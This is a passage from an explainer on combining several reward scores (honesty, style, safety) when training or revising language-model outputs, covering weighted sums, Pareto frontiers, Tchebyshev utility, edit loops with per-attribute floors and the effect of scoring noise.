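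Liang and colleagues make a more basic objection, that GDPO "remains a form of implicit reward weighting". The dizziness example supports this objection, because the standard deviation is 0.10 for honesty and 0.17 for style, so GDPO gives a point of honesty about 1.7 times as much weight as a point of style. Nobody chose that ratio, and it would change with a different group of answers. ArmoRM, which sets its weights from the prompt, and COVER, which adjusts them during training, also combine the scores in a weighted sum.

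PRISM, an alternative from Liang and colleagues, trains one model to act as several versions, one for each reward and one that represents failure on any of them. To choose each word, PRISM adds the reward-specific versions' ratings of possible next words and subtracts the failure version's ratings. PRISM scored higher than GDPO on both helpfulness and safety in all three test sets. Someone still has to choose how much each version counts, but can change this without retraining the model.

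### Balanced answers that no weights can select

Better weights cannot always solve the problem. Consider three possible answers that score as follows on honesty and style.

| Answer | Honesty | Style |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.9 |

All three are on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option matches or beats on every attribute. Q is the balanced choice, but it never has the highest weighted sum. If honesty has weight w and style has weight 1 − w, P scores 0.2 + 0.7w, R scores 0.9 − 0.7w, and Q always scores 0.5. P and R both score 0.55 at w = 0.5, and at any other weight one of them scores higher than that.

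On a graph of honesty against style, all options with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. As this line moves outwards, the last option it touches has the highest total. Q lies behind the line that joins P and R, so the last option touched is always P or R, never Q. A frontier with an inward dent like this is non-convex. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) applies the argument to language models and notes that the problem is particularly serious when a model generates new answers throughout training.

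Other rules can select Q. Its product is 0.25, compared with 0.18 for P and R, and its lowest score is also the best of the three. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) describes a more general rule, the Tchebyshev utility, which measures an option's largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable score on each attribute:

largest value of wᵢ × |scoreᵢ − bestᵢ|

The rule picks the option with the smallest result. With equal weights of 1, it picks Q, whose largest shortfall is 0.4, compared with 0.7 for each of the others. With suitable weights, it can find any point on the frontier, including those in a dent.

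A rule that can find balanced answers may still fail to protect honesty. If shortfalls are measured from the best score on each attribute among the four versions of the dizziness answer, edit A's largest shortfall is 0.25, on safety, and edit B's is 0.30, on style, so the rule chooses edit A. Doubling honesty's weight makes the rule choose edit B. A weighted sum can also choose edit B if honesty has enough weight, so non-convexity doesn't cause the problem in this example.

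It is unclear how much non-convexity matters in practice. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that non-linear rules can in principle reach the non-convex parts of the frontier, but that some of them made training signals too noisy. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), which concerns edits to models, not text, compared a weighted sum, which cannot reach those parts, with a method that can. In an experiment on reducing bias, the two produced similar frontiers, although the weighted sum required trying more combinations of weights.

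Averages can also make a dent seem harmless. A model that writes P half the time and R half the time averages 0.55 on both attributes, which beats Q, even though each user receives an answer that is either dishonest or badly written.

### Small edits and a way back

A program that revises a text repeatedly can limit damage by making small, specific changes and undoing those that don't work. *CRAFTER* (2026) describes a system that does both for scientific figures. A model proposes several layouts, and an image generator draws them. A second model scores the result on six dimensions, lists its defects and suggests corrections. A third turns these into typed edits, changes of a defined kind such as resizing a named element or adding a layout constraint.

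The typed edits update a shared description of the figure, and the generator draws the next version from that description. With ordinary written feedback, instructions accumulate and can conflict, such as a request to enlarge the title followed by one to reduce white space. If a new version is worse than an earlier one, the system returns to the best version so far. Removing any one of the main components lowered the system's score by 5 to 9 points.

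The same approach could work for text, where a typed edit might split a sentence, replace a word or delete a repetition. Edit A would become a series of changes, so a program could keep the shorter advice about standing up slowly but reject the change from "may be causing" to "are causing". If edit A is a single rewrite, the program has to either accept the overconfidence or lose the improvements in style.

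Whether returning to the best version is safe depends on how "best" is defined. CRAFTER uses an overall score to choose the best version, and a text editor that did the same could keep edit A. A loop with a floor could instead work as follows.

1. The program saves the original draft and its score on each attribute.
2. A model proposes one typed edit to the best version so far.
3. Judges score the result on each attribute.
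4. The program rejects the edit if any score is more than 0.05 below the original draft's.
5. If the edit passes and raises the total, the result becomes the best version so far. Otherwise, the program keeps the previous one.
6. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, or when several edits in a row have failed.

In step 4, the program has to compare each version with the original draft. If it compared each version only with the one before, four rounds could each lower honesty by 0.05 and together lower it as much as edit A does.

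### Objections to floors

Scoring errors can block good edits. If the measured change in each attribute has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, an edit that changes nothing has a 16% chance of appearing to lower any one attribute by more than 0.05. With four attributes and independent errors, it passes 0.84⁴, or about 50%, of the time. Edit B, which improves three attributes, would pass about 80% of the time.

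Averaging four independent measurements halves the error, and the harmless edit then passes 91% of the time. Repeated scores from the same judge share some of its mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. Errors can also let through an edit that really lowers one attribute by 0.10. It has a 16% chance of passing on that attribute after a single measurement, and if a program tries ten such edits, at least one will probably pass. Developers have to decide whether it is worse to reject a harmless edit or accept a harmful one. They might require strong evidence that an edit doesn't reduce honesty in medical advice, but reject an edit for its style only if there is strong evidence of a loss.

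Strict rules can also slow progress by discarding useful answers. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined which answers GD²PO's strict filter removes when a model learns to use software tools. With two rewards, one for correctness and one for longer written reasoning, 23% of the discarded answers matched the correct solution exactly. The filter removed them because they had less reasoning than average. With a third reward for format, the figure was 27%. Whether the filter kept an answer also depended on the other answers in its group. When the researchers increased the group size from 4 to 64, the filter's decision changed for 16% of answers with two rewards and 27% with three.

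They solve this by comparing answers in pairs. If one answer is a Pareto improvement on another, the model learns to prefer it, even if the filter has discarded one or both. Between 87% and 88% of discarded answers could be paired with another answer in this way. On two small Qwen3 models, adding these pairs gave better results than GRPO, GDPO or GD²PO. In the dizziness example, the strict filter would discard all four versions, since each is above average on some attributes and below on others. The pairwise method would still teach the model one thing from them, but only that edit B is better than the draft.

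A minimum score for helpfulness could block edits whose losses are worth accepting, such as the revision that replaced shoplifting tips with advice about food banks. OpenAI's definition of helpfulness partly avoids this problem, because a safe alternative can also earn a high score. Developers could also set different minimums for different kinds of request, or ask a person to decide when an edit greatly improves one attribute but moderately worsens another.

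A floor still requires someone to decide how much one attribute is worth in terms of another. A limit of 0.05 allows honesty to fall by up to 0.05 for any gain in the total, and rules out a larger fall however large the gain. Someone has to choose that number, just as someone has to choose λ's target in Safe RLHF or the threshold in GD²PO. But a limit on each attribute is easier to check than a set of weights. A developer can see whether an edit lowered honesty by more than 0.05, whereas the effect of giving honesty 40% of the weight depends on how much every other score changes.
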